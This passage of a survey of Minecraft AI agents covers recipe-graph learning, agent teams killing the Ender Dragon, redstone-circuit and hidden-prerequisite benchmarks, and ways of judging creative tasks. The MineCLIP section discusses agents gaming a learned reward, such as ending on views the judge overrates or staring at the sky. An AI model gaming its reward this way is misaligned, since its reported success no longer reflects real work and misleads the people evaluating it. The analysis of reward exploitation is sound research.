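which contains the items it has that should lead to something it doesn't have. If it has planks and Codex predicts that planks make both sticks and doors, planks are in the frontier. If the target is a wooden pickaxe, DECKARD pursues the sticks and ignores the doors. It then plays the game and records a new link in the graph when it obtains a new item. When repeated attempts from the whole frontier fail, it begins exploring from any item it has obtained, so a wrong guess does not trap it permanently.

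Codex incorrectly predicted, for example, that players can collect glass without tools or crafting, when they have to smelt it from sand. DECKARD discovered the correct recipe through play and made glass.

DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps of play with Codex's guesses and 32 million without them. Without the guesses, the agent trained separate skills for an average of 15 materials, most of them irrelevant to the pickaxe. Once trained, however, the two versions had the same success rate. Voyager's library similarly sped up learning without raising the final result.

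The version without Codex also demonstrates, on a small scale, backward search with no recalled recipes. It built the recipe graph entirely from its own experience and then followed the graph to the target. But it started from VPT's network, so it had already learned from recorded play how to chop trees and dig.

Nottingham and colleagues also introduced errors into a correct recipe graph before giving it to DECKARD. In some runs they added sand as a false ingredient, and in others they removed a real ingredient or tool. The graph then no longer matched the game, much as it would if the game's recipes had changed. DECKARD still learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than the version with no guidance, even when the graph contained many errors.

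If an agent's plan leaves out an ingredient, crafting fails and reveals the mistake, but an unnecessary ingredient may go unnoticed, because an agent that gathers sand it doesn't need can still make the pickaxe. An agent that wrongly believed mining redstone required a diamond pickaxe could waste hours looking for diamonds, make the compass and never learn that an iron pickaxe was enough.

Nottingham and colleagues report DECKARD's success rates only for targets up to stone tools, a furnace and glass, so the results do not cover the compass. They trained the agent on each target until it obtained the item, which is easier than zero-shot success. Crafting takes a single action, but the agent needs a separately trained skill for each material it collects, so collecting redstone for a compass would require more training.

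XENON, the agent in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, also corrects faulty recipes through experience, using fixed rules to update its knowledge. Its researchers compared it with a simpler method that gives a language model an item, the model's earlier guess at the ingredients and records of recent failures, then asks the model for a better list.

*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* reports success rates of 100% for XENON, 75% for self-correction and 9% for DECKARD outside Minecraft, in a text-based cooking game where agents must discover which actions work and what they require. DECKARD's low score suggests that an agent can learn recipes by trial in one game and still fail when the actions themselves are unfamiliar. The self-correction result is also relevant to Voyager, which relies on GPT-4 to repair its own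 plans, although Voyager's crafting messages name the missing ingredients, so GPT-4 has less to guess.

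## General coding agents: the Ender Dragon and redstone circuits

Voyager gave GPT-4 components built for Minecraft, including a prompt that proposed tasks and a critic that checked them. General coding agents lack such components. In 2026, researchers tested general coding agents on two problems that no crafting recipe solves. Four agents running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon killed the Ender Dragon, which takes thousands of dependent steps. Agents running on older models attempted a much smaller problem, and even the best of them could not reliably wire one button to four lamps.

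### The route to the dragon

The dragon had been a research target for years. In 2022, Fan and colleagues listed killing it, starting with nothing in a new world, among their long-term goals. Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, later called it an even bigger target for AI than diamonds in Scientific American.

The dragon lives in the End, which players reach through a portal in an underground structure called a stronghold. The agents needed twelve Eyes of Ender to open their portal. Each eye combines an ender pearl, which tall monsters called Endermen drop, with blaze powder, which comes from fiery monsters in the Nether. Players reach the Nether through another portal, which has an obsidian frame. In the End, ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars keep healing the dragon.

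| Time into the run | What the team had done |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Begun dividing up the work in the game's chat |
| 1 h 42 min | Lit a portal to the Nether |
| About 5 h 30 min | Stored 15 ender pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | Calculated where the stronghold was |
| 13 h 17 min | Opened the portal to the End |
| About 21 h | Found a way to reach the healing crystals |
| 27 h 14 min | Killed the dragon |

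In the paragraph that set the objective, Faldor and colleagues allowed the agents any means within the rules of survival mode and left them to divide the work. They also gave the agents the general instructions used in any environment, which were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. The agents therefore had a partial substitute for Voyager's critic and skill library, although they had to write the tools and lessons themselves.

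The four agents wrote 2,783 programs before the win. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer handles crafting. All four agents used a helper function with the fix, which appears in 655 programs. Another helper, which stops code still running after a program times out, appears in 1,519.

The team also died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per agent, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. The agents won largely because they could recover from failure. Unlike Voyager, they dropped their inventory when they died. When one agent drowned carrying all twelve eyes, it and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the eyes lay and when they would vanish. The third agent picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare.

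The four agents used about 109 player-hours in total. Human players take a median of 45 hours to complete the game's main story, according to the site HowLongToBeat.

### Triangulating the stronghold

A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, which in this world was more than a kilometre from the team's village. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed.

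Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the places where the agent threw the eyes, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the directions in which they flew, all measured on a flat map with coordinates $x$ and $z$. The lines cross where

$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2, \qquad t_1 = \frac{(P_2-P_1)\times u_2}{u_1\times u_2},$$

with $a \times b = a_x b_z - a_z b_x$. The agent threw the first eye from $(17.5, -164.5)$, and it flew in the direction $(0.324, -0.946)$. Following that line for about 1,280 blocks leads to the crossing point, $(432, -1376)$. The portal room was 43 blocks away, at $(463, -1406)$.

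The error is about 3% of the distance. When the two directions are almost parallel, $u_1 \times u_2$ is close to zero, and a tiny error in either of them moves the crossing point a long way. Some of the 43 blocks may not be error, because the eye flies towards the stronghold and the portal room is only one part of it.

The agent almost certainly recalled the method, since players have located strongholds this way for years and guides explain how. But it couldn't have found the coordinates in a guide, because they differ in every world. The agent also had to find the flying eye among the objects that Mineflayer reports, detect when the eye disappeared, and combine the new measurements with those from the earlier throw.

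This goes beyond a memorized routine, since a fixed sequence of actions would lead to the wrong place in a new world. Still, applying a known formula to new measurements is a much smaller achievement than inventing the method. A tester could check whether an agent understands the method by making eyes fly at a right angle to the true direction. An agent that only followed the recalled procedure would dig in the wrong place, while one that understood why it worked could notice the mismatch, turn both lines by 90 degrees and find the stronghold.

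### Reaching the crystals

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents used code to read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and wrote rules for the fight, such as approaching only while the dragon was perched.

About 21 hours into the run, an agent pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also found a way to reach them without a pickaxe. An agent could stack dirt to climb beside each pillar, punch the crystal, then dig back down by hand. The team spent four hours and 40 minutes destroying all ten crystals. An agent with 2.5 of its 20 health points left killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

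It is well known that the crystals heal the dragon, and guides usually tell players to destroy them first. An agent following a complete plan recalled from text would have started with the crystals, but this team found its method more than seven hours after opening the portal. Perhaps the model recalled the fact only after seeing the dragon's health readings, or the agents may have already known about the crystals but had no way to get up to them.

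The dirt pillars are better evidence of means-end reasoning than the triangulation. The agent kept the subgoal of reaching a crystal, did without a tool that seemed necessary, and used dirt instead, which can be dug by hand. But stacking blocks to gain height is an ordinary Minecraft technique, so the agent probably recalled it and worked out only that it would solve this shortage.

Another of the team's rules is harder to attribute to a guide. The dragon sometimes got stuck, and the agents concluded that if they all left the End, the server would unload it and the dragon would reset. Seventeen and a half hours in, all four jumped into the void within six minutes and respawned in the Overworld. Human players also jump into the void to get home, but a guide is less likely to cover a dragon stuck on a server like this one.

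### What the agents were given

Gemini 4 Argon recalled knowledge of both Minecraft and Mineflayer. Faldor and colleagues present the run as a test of whether the model could turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork over a day, rather than whether it could play an unfamiliar game. Much of the plan may therefore have come from recall.

The agents also had web search among their ordinary software tools. They probably did not use it to look up a walkthrough, since none of their game programs made a network request and no web source appears in their chat or in the report of a fifth agent that observed the run. However, the programs and chat might not show a search made outside the game.

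Mineflayer gives its users hidden information, including the dragon's exact health, which human players see only as a bar. An agent that can log this number can much more easily connect each recovery to the crystals that caused it.

The game was set to Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on the two harder settings and hunger cannot kill a player. The server restarted six times, which paused the game for about 20 minutes in total.

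Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, their first attempt, which succeeded. By the calculation applied earlier to Voyager's three attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 2.5%. The run proves that such a team can kill the dragon, but it is very weak evidence of how often it would.

### Other attempts at the dragon

An independent project had already killed the dragon on 15 September 2026 with a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this and claim the first complete autonomous win only among agents that use the standard Mineflayer library, with no other game-specific tools written by people and no world scouted in advance. Another project killed the dragon on Peaceful difficulty in one fixed world chosen for speedrunning, which is a much weaker test of generalization because the project's developers could prepare for that world.

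The Claude agent had 37 ready-made, high-level Minecraft tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, it won in 3 hours and 56 minutes, with 388 tool calls and one death, and cost about $93. The Gemini team's win cost about $520 at introductory prices. The Claude agent played on Normal difficulty, so its lower death count was not due to an easier game.

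A ready-made tool contains code that a person has already written and debugged. The Gemini agents had to fix errors in their own movement, crafting and combat code, which they often discovered by dying. The Claude agent could presumably skip much of that work. The comparison suggests that the Gemini team spent much of its time learning to act reliably and less working out what the goal required, though it can't isolate the effect of the tools because the model, the number of agents and the world also differed.

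In a third attempt, the evaluation company Vals AI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours, but it never reached the dragon. Beebom reports that the agent remarked on mistaking sugar cane for a creeper, a monster that explodes, and on chasing "dark pink pixels" that were pigs. So it seems to have played from the screen, whereas an agent using Mineflayer would receive the names of nearby plants and creatures as text.

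Astra built a semi-automatic blaze farm, collected six blaze rods and killed more than six Endermen, which gave it three of the twelve pearls it needed. Each rod makes two portions of blaze powder, so six rods are exactly enough for twelve eyes. Collecting six is consistent with planning backwards from the portal, but the number could also have come from a guide. Vals AI said the model had gone further in Minecraft than any other AI system. Given the Claude agent's win, that can be true only among agents that play from the screen.

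Astra then stored everything in a chest, and a creeper blew up the chest and the bed beside it. Astra spent the next several hours farming potatoes. A little farming might have served the goal by providing food, but an agent still planning for the dragon should soon have gone back to collecting rods and pearls. Astra repeatedly wrote itself reminders to carry critical items, so it had learned from the loss, but it had more trouble returning to the long plan.

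The contrast with the Gemini team is only suggestive. Gemini's agents also lost items to explosions, but they had teammates, shared notes, and a code interface that gave them exact information about what was nearby. Running Astra through Mineflayer, or Gemini 4 Argon from the screen, would show how much of the difference comes from the controls.

### Lamp circuits in SciCrafter

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents SciCrafter, a benchmark in which the agent must build a circuit so that one press of a button lights a number of lamps in a given pattern. Many guides cover strongholds and dragons, but a guide helps less with this task.

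The agent must build the circuit within ten blocks of a central point in a flat, empty world. It has unlimited materials, places blocks by command and reads their states as text. Failures therefore can't come from a missing ingredient, a monster or poor mouse control.

The main material is redstone dust, the powder that also goes into a compass. Laid on the ground, it acts as wire under these rules:

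- Dust connects to its neighbours to the north, south, east and west, but never diagonally. It also joins any dust beside it, whether or not the builder wants it to.
- A signal starts at a strength of 15 and loses one unit with each block, so a line of dust longer than 15 blocks goes dead.
- A repeater restores the signal to full strength, but it works in only one direction and delays the signal by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

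There are five families of task, each with its own required pattern.

| Family | What the lamps must do |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | All light within 0.05 seconds of one another |
| Branching | The same, from a trunk line with at least one T-junction |
| Sequential | Light one after another with set delays |
| Equal delay | Light together although they are at different distances |
| Pulse | Stay lit for a set time, then go out |

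Each family has five levels, with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lamps. In the simultaneous family, each increase introduces a new problem. Four lamps need only basic wiring. With eight, some lamps lie on a diagonal from the centre, so the circuit needs smaller hubs branching off a central one. At 16, the builder has to ration the signal's strength, and at 32, crowded lines start joining by accident. With 64 lamps, the circuit needs repeaters, which create a timing problem.

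Suppose that one lamp is 20 blocks along the wire from the button and another is five blocks away. The distant lamp needs a repeater, which delays it by at least 0.1 seconds, twice the permitted difference. The nearby lamp must therefore have a repeater too, purely to make it late. If the unavoidable delay on the path to lamp $i$ is $D_i$, the builder must add

$$\max_j D_j - D_i$$

to that path. An agent that looked at each lamp separately would never do this, because the nearby lamp works perfectly well by itself. The extra repeater makes sense only as a means to the overall goal.

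The agent may press the button up to 50 times per task. After each press it sees which blocks changed state and when, but it gets no feedback on whether it has met the requirement. Zhou and colleagues ran eight language models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Each model worked through every family from level 1 to level 5, carrying its experience forward, and repeated the whole set of 25 tasks eight times.

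They also tried two forms of help. The first was a hint, a short label for the missing knowledge, such as "Signal-Strength-Decay". The second was another agent that acted as a scientist. The main agent could ask it a question, such as how long a button stays pressed, and the scientist then ran controlled experiments, repeated each three times and recorded the result in shared notes. The scientist's button presses counted towards the limit of 50.

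The table gives success rates for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model.

| Level | Lamps | No help | Hints | Scientist | Hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 57.5% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 32.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 16 | 27.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 32 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All levels | | 26.0% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 64.0% |

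GPT-5.2 was practically level with it, at 25.5% without help and 60.0% with both kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.0% and 59.0%. (The paper's text says that the unaided model fails completely at level 4, but its own figures show a few successes.)

No model completed a level-5 task under any of these conditions. Each zero in the table covers 40 attempts, so the true success rate could be as high as about 9%. Zhou and colleagues show a working circuit for 32 lamps but none for 64, and they give no human scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure at level 5 is due to the agents and how much to the 50-press limit.

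The failures at level 1 are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro failed two of its eight attempts in the simultaneous family, even though four lamps need no repeaters there and the agent had 50 chances to see what went wrong. Across the five families, it failed 17 of its 40 level 1 attempts.

### What the hints and the scientist measured

Zhou and colleagues use these results to divide the agents' shortcomings into four gaps. If $P$ is the success rate under given conditions, three of the gaps are

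$$\delta_{\text{identify}} = P(\text{hints}) - P(\text{no help}),$$
$$\delta_{\text{discover}} = P(\text{hints, scientist}) - P(\text{hints}),$$
$$\delta_{\text{apply}} = 1 - P(\text{hints, scientist}).$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, the three gaps are 26.5, 11.5 and 36.0 percentage points. The researchers interpret them as weaknesses in recognizing what the model needs to find out, in running experiments, and in using what it knows. A fourth gap, for recording knowledge, is the difference in score between two formats for the shared notes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.0% when it chose its own format and 64.0% with a fixed format of claim, proof, constraints and example. With 200 attempts each, this 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

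Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are only a proxy for separate abilities. A hint tells the agent what to investigate, but it also reveals that there is something to investigate, which might lead an agent to experiment when it would otherwise keep rebuilding the same circuit. The scientist may likewise help just by prompting experiments, regardless of how it designs them.

Some hints also nearly give the answer. "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration" names both the component the agent needs and what it does. A language model trained on text about redstone may need only that phrase to recall the rest, in which case the hint improves recall more than the choice of research question. The scientist also had access to a basic Minecraft wiki, so some of its contribution could come from there.

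The size of each gap depends on the order in which the researchers add the help. The scientist raises the success rate by 11.5 points if the agent already has hints, but by 9.0 if it doesn't. The gaps also overlap, because the scientist's gain already includes the benefit of the better note format. Zhou and colleagues say that the four gaps and the unaided success rate add up to 100%, but for Gemini 3 Pro they would add up to 106%.

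The remaining 36 points cover anything that the two kinds of help failed to fix, including spatial errors, faulty code and lost context, so they are a gap in applying knowledge only by definition.

Individual circuits are equally hard to classify. In one faulty version of the 32-lamp task, four repeaters face the wrong way and leave 24 lamps dark, which looks like a building mistake. In another, half the lamps are on separate sections that aren't connected to the button. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agent's failure to recognize what it didn't know, but the agent might have known that the lamps needed a connection and lost track of its layout.

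The results do establish that the agents could do much more than they did unaided. Hints roughly doubled the success rate of most models, even though the agents still had to design the circuits and place the blocks themselves. The agents could often build a working circuit once they had the right question.

### Why the dragon fell and the lamps stayed dark

The two results differ in too many ways to support the conclusion that agents can follow a documented route but cannot discover how something works.

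The models are the most obvious difference. Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the dragon attempts used the newer Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. There is indirect evidence that the newer models are better at discovery. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra turned the mechanics of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle environments into compact logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These puzzles don't involve redstone or building in three dimensions, but they require an agent to work out the rules for itself, so SciCrafter's scores may understate what current agents can do.

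The Gemini team also had far more room for error in its dragon run. Its four players made about 24,000 calls to the model and could die any number of times, while an agent in SciCrafter had 50 presses per circuit. The players had died 50 times in total long before they reached the End.

SciCrafter uses documented mechanisms such as signal strength and repeaters, which wikis explain in detail. Zhou and colleagues argue that models can't recall the finer points reliably, partly because the rules differ between editions of the game, and they plan to randomize the rules. In the version they tested, however, a model could succeed by recalling the facts and combining them correctly. The benchmark is therefore closer to designing an unfamiliar structure from known rules than to discovering a new mechanism.

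Testing Gemini 4 Argon on these circuits would help separate the explanations, especially if the tester also changed a rule, such as making signals stop after nine blocks instead of 15. A model that succeeded only under the ordinary rules would probably be relying on recall. Success under both sets of rules would be the best evidence so far that a Minecraft agent can learn an unfamiliar mechanism and plan with it.

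### MineExplorer and hidden prerequisites

Another way to make recall less useful is to choose tasks that need little knowledge of Minecraft. In *MINEEXPLORER*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 3,382 basic tasks from MCU, Zheng and colleagues' task suite, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether someone who had never played the game could work out each one from common sense. This filter kept 1,497 tasks, including hunting a sheep, and removed others such as crafting a piston and brewing a potion. Crafting a compass would probably fail too, since nothing in ordinary life suggests its recipe.

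A team of language-model agents then joined these into chains of one to four tasks, which Ju and colleagues call hops, and built a small scene for each chain. The instruction states only the final goal, so the agent must infer the prerequisites. If the goal is a block of ore, for example, the agent may have to work out that it needs a tool first. People checked all 1,039 scenes and kept 813. A program checks whether the agent completes each task in the chain.

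The agent receives up to 20 recent screen images and chooses keyboard and mouse actions. Each attempt lasts three minutes of game time. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent completed the final goal.

| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
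| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 5.8% |

The length of the chain explains part of this decline. If Claude Opus 4.6 completed each task independently at its single-task success rate of 77.7%, the earlier formula would predict 60% for two hops and 36% for four. Its actual results are much lower, so something else also makes the chains harder.

In chains of two, three and four hops, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 57%, 55% and 53% of the individual tasks. Its success rate per task was about 20 points lower in chains than on single tasks, but barely changed as the chains grew longer. Tasks in a chain are not really independent, but if they were, the model would complete about 32% of two-hop chains and 8% of four-hop chains at these rates, which is close to the observed 32.7% and 12.3%.

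Ju and colleagues attribute the decline to the need to infer and coordinate hidden prerequisites. That is plausible, but their study of Claude Opus 4.6's failures points mainly to navigation. By far the most common problem was that the agent failed to find or reach its target. Pursuing the wrong goal, the clearest sign of a planning error, accounted for only about 10% of the failures. Some planning errors may have been counted as navigation failures, because an agent that doesn't know what it needs will also wander without finding it.

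Successful attempts took far less than the three-minute time limit. Claude Opus 4.6 needed an average of 107 steps, or about 11 seconds of game time, to complete a chain of two or more tasks. Agents that went wrong rarely recovered in the time left.

Game knowledge probably still helped. The filter's instructions class mining diamond ore as common sense because it resembles mining any other ore. But in Minecraft it also requires an iron pickaxe, so a model that recalls this has an advantage over one that must find out. Claude Opus 4.6 may have had a further advantage because it filtered the tasks and generated the scenes. Ju and colleagues argue that human checking and automatic scoring reduce this risk, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's similar results suggest that any advantage was small.

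## How success on creative tasks is defined and judged

A program can score MineExplorer's chains of tasks, but a person or a model must judge a creative task. Creative tasks also differ from crafting tasks in ways that affect the agent as well as its score.

### Why a haunted house differs from a compass

| Task | Can a program check success? | Reward for training | Recipe to work backwards from | Goal |
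|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft a compass | Yes | Easy to give at success, laborious for the steps before | Yes | Exact |
| Build a snow golem | Yes, by checking that the golem appears | The same | Yes | Exact |
| Find an ocean | Only with an expensive search of the world | From a model that scores video | None needed | Fairly clear |
| Build a haunted house with a zombie inside | Only the zombie | From a model or from people | No | Vague |

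Without a program to test for success, an agent's performance is harder to measure but no worse. The lack of a reward affects only agents that learn from rewards. These agents often have a similar problem on crafting tasks, because a reward that comes only on success gives them little to learn from.

When a task has no recipe, a planner needs a design before it can work backwards to the materials. A vague goal makes success hard to judge even when the design is good, because two judges may disagree about whether a finished house looks haunted.

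These difficulties don't always occur together. A snow golem is a structure, but it has a fixed recipe and an exact test for success. Readers therefore can't tell which difficulties an agent faces just because a task is called creative.

### MineDojo's high creative scores

Fan and colleagues trained a twelve-task agent that averaged about 94% on the four creative tasks and 43% on the eight programmatic ones. This result suggests that creative tasks are not harder as a class.

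| Creative task | Supplies | Success according to MineCLIP | MineCLIP's agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | None | 99.1% | 98.7 |
| Find an ocean | None | 95.1% | 100.0 |
| Dig a hole | Iron shovel | 85.8% | 99.4 |
| Lay carpet on a floor | Carpets | 96.5% | 97.4 |

None of these creative tasks needs a design or a chain of tools. The programmatic tasks included fights with an Enderman, which the agent never won, and with a zombie pigman, which it won 6.5% of the time. The comparison is therefore between easy creative tasks and some hard programmatic ones.

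Fan and colleagues classed the portal and ocean tasks as creative because the simulator has no record of where these features are in a newly generated world, and scanning the whole world for them would be impractical. But the portal task requires the agent to enter the Nether, and a program could check whether it had arrived. The technical label "creative" therefore partly reflects which tests the researchers found convenient.

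The scores also depend on the video-text model MineCLIP, which provided the only reward for creative tasks and determined which attempts counted as successes. The twelve-task agent learned by imitating earlier agents' successful attempts, which on creative tasks could only have been selected using MineCLIP. An error in MineCLIP could therefore affect the reward, the training examples and the final score in the same direction.

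### What agreement with people establishes

To test MineCLIP as a judge, Fan and colleagues had people assemble 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each creative task. They averaged MineCLIP's reward over each attempt, then clustered the averages into a high group and a low group. An attempt counted as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the two groups' centres.

They compared the results with the human labels using the F1 score. If $TP$ is the number of successes that the judge recognizes, $FP$ the number of failures that it accepts and $FN$ the number of successes that it misses, then

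$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

The score of 97.4 for laying carpet corresponds to about five mistakes in 200 attempts. A judge that called every attempt a success would score 66.7 on the same balanced set, so MineCLIP clearly distinguished success from failure.

This agreement doesn't rule out an agent exploiting the judge. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, and the judge recognizes all of these but also accepts a share $a$ of the failures. The reported success rate is then

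$$s + (1-s)\,a.$$

If $s$ is 50%, the reported rate is 51% when $a$ is 2% and 94% when $a$ is 88%. In the curated attempts, $a$ is small for the failures that people selected. Training could change the agent's failures, though, because it strengthens any behaviour the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

On creative tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in MineCLIP's match $P_G$ at each step, to stop agents from profiting by staring at a portal. But over an attempt of $T$ steps, these changes add up to

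$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(P_{G,t}-P_{G,t-1}) = P_{G,T}-P_{G,0},$$

ignoring the slight discount on later rewards. The agent still gains by ending on any view that MineCLIP overrates. The agents that looked at the sky when Jiang and colleagues rewarded them for hunting chickens are an example of such a mistake, although their reward used a different formula.

Fan and colleagues' results also show that a model that judges finished attempts well can be a poor source of reward. OpenAI's original CLIP, which had no Minecraft training, scored 98.4 at recognizing successful searches for an ocean. Yet agents trained with CLIP as their reward found the ocean in only 9.9% of attempts, as judged by MineCLIP. CLIP's scores may have given the agents too little guidance during the search, so this result isn't evidence that the agents exploited the reward.

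There is no direct evidence that MineCLIP scored the twelve-task agent's failed attempts as successes. Digging a hole with a shovel is easy, and the agent may really have succeeded nearly every time. Human ratings of a random sample of the trained agent's attempts would have tested this much better than the curated set did.

MineCLIP was less reliable at judging more complex activities. For each of five further tasks, Fan and colleagues labelled 50 YouTube segments and tested the model on these and a set of negative examples. It scored 95.9 for riding a minecart and 91.4 for building a fence, but 78.7 for a farm and 63.7 for a house. If the positive and negative sets were the same size, labelling every segment a house would have scored slightly higher.

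### People as judges: the BASALT competitions

The MineRL BASALT competitions used people as judges. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed four tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. Competitors received a written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. The judges used the same descriptions.

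*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2022 competition, which kept the four tasks and attracted 63 teams. The table gives the best team's rating on each task and the ratings of two expert players.

| Task | Supplies | Time limit | Best team | Expert players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave without digging down from the surface | None listed | 3 minutes | 0.56 | 1.94 and 2.52 |
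| Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | Water bucket, cobblestone, stone tools | 5 minutes | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 |
| Build a pen beside a village house and enclose at least two animals of one kind | Fences, gates, animal food | 5 minutes | 0.28 | 2.46 and 2.52 |
| Build a house in the style of the village and give a brief tour | Building materials | 12 minutes | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 |

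The organizers ran every agent in the same worlds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched two videos of the same task, chose the better one or called a draw, and explained their choice. They had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. The organizers removed 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 answers from 65 workers.

TrueSkill turned these choices into ratings. Like Elo, it raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, but it also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The organizers then rescaled each task's ratings by

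$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for that task. A score of 1 therefore means at least one standard deviation above the average entry. It has no fixed relation to the share of attempts that succeed, so nobody can compare it with a 28% success rate for crafting a compass. If every entrant improved by the same amount, the scores would stay the same.

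The winning team, GoUp, averaged 0.73 across the four tasks, while the two people averaged 2.17 and 2.43. A baseline that imitated the recordings averaged -0.32, and an agent that acted at random averaged -1.35.

Agents did not consistently fall further behind people on tasks with vaguer goals. The best team came closest to the weaker expert on the waterfall task, even though the task description asks for beauty. It was furthest behind on the animal pen, the easiest of the four goals to check, since a program could in principle count the animals inside a closed fence. Pouring a bucket of water down a mountain takes few steps, while the pen requires the agent to lure animals and close a fence around them. Control and coordination were probably a greater obstacle than the lack of a success test.

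A high rating didn't show that an agent had designed anything. GoUp built its houses with hand-written action sequences for pillars, walls and doors, and used the screen image to choose the next sequence and correct the direction it faced. UniTeam, which came second, searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied the actions that followed. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations became too different. This method was close to replaying a memorized routine, and it had the best score for finding caves.

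Two other teams tried to learn a reward from human preferences, the approach the competition was meant to encourage. One of them, KAIROS, asked people to choose between videos of its agent and fitted a reward $r$ so that the chance of preferring video $A$ to video $B$ matched

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

KAIROS averaged -0.36 and the other team, KABasalt, -0.38, both slightly below the imitation baseline. The rules limited training to four days on one older graphics processor and ten hours of human feedback, so these results don't show that the approach fails in general.

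Judges often saw no difference between the agents, calling a draw in 28% of comparisons for caves and 44% each for houses and pens. The overall draw rate was 80% in 2021. Milani and colleagues note that the switch from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may explain part of the drop.

The BASALT ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the language-model planners and coding agents described earlier. After the competition, *BEDD* (2023) introduced a dataset and benchmark. According to Zheng and colleagues, it divides each judgement into subgoals and qualities such as human likeness, but it is hard to use at scale because it relies on human raters. Their benchmark, MCU, uses a vision-language model as the judge.

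### How MCU generates and scores tasks

Zheng and colleagues also designed MCU in response to MineDojo's list of creative tasks. They found duplicates in the list, such as "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal", and objected that MineDojo provides no starting conditions for the tasks. They also said that many of the tasks are too hard even for human players, giving as examples a life-sized replica of your house, a transport system for your city and a working redstone calculator.

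This last criticism is partly unfair, because players have built redstone calculators. The house replica is a better example of a bad task, because the agent has no house to copy and a judge would have nothing to compare the building with.

MCU drew its tasks from earlier benchmarks, the game's data, the Minecraft Wiki and brainstorming with experts and language models. Zheng and colleagues excluded complex architecture and automated redstone circuits from the tasks that they took from earlier benchmarks. MCU prepares and scores a task as follows:

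1. GPT-4o receives the task and writes game commands that set up the world. For "decorate the cave", these supply torches, poppies, item frames, flower pots and red dye.
2. GPT-4o checks its own setup, and the simulator runs the commands. If there is an error, such as a sheep hunt with only cows nearby, GPT-4o tries again.
3. GPT-4o writes criteria for six qualities: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creative attempts.
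4. The agent plays, and MCU takes one frame in every 30 from the recording, or one every 1.5 seconds.
5. GPT-4o receives the frames and criteria, cites evidence for each quality and scores it from 0 to 1.

The supplies in step 1 remove much of the planning, as does the diamond ore that MCU can place beside an agent, and they also suggest what would make the cave attractive. The criteria in step 3 make vague goals more exact. In the example that Zheng and colleagues give GPT-4o, progress on a house means building four walls, a roof and a door. The instructions exclude artistic quality from this measure, so a plain box could earn full marks for progress.

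### How closely the scores match human ratings

Zheng and colleagues compared the scores with the judgements of 20 expert players, using videos of agents and people on 60 tasks. In one test, the players compared two videos of the same task and chose the better one, called a tie or said both were bad. The researchers kept only the 236 pairs where the players preferred one video, and measured how well each automatic judge predicted that preference. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 50.

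| Kind of task | MineCLIP | GPT-4o with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Building | 45.0 | 85.0 |
| Crafting | 44.0 | 62.0 |
| Mining | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Exploring | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 84.0 |

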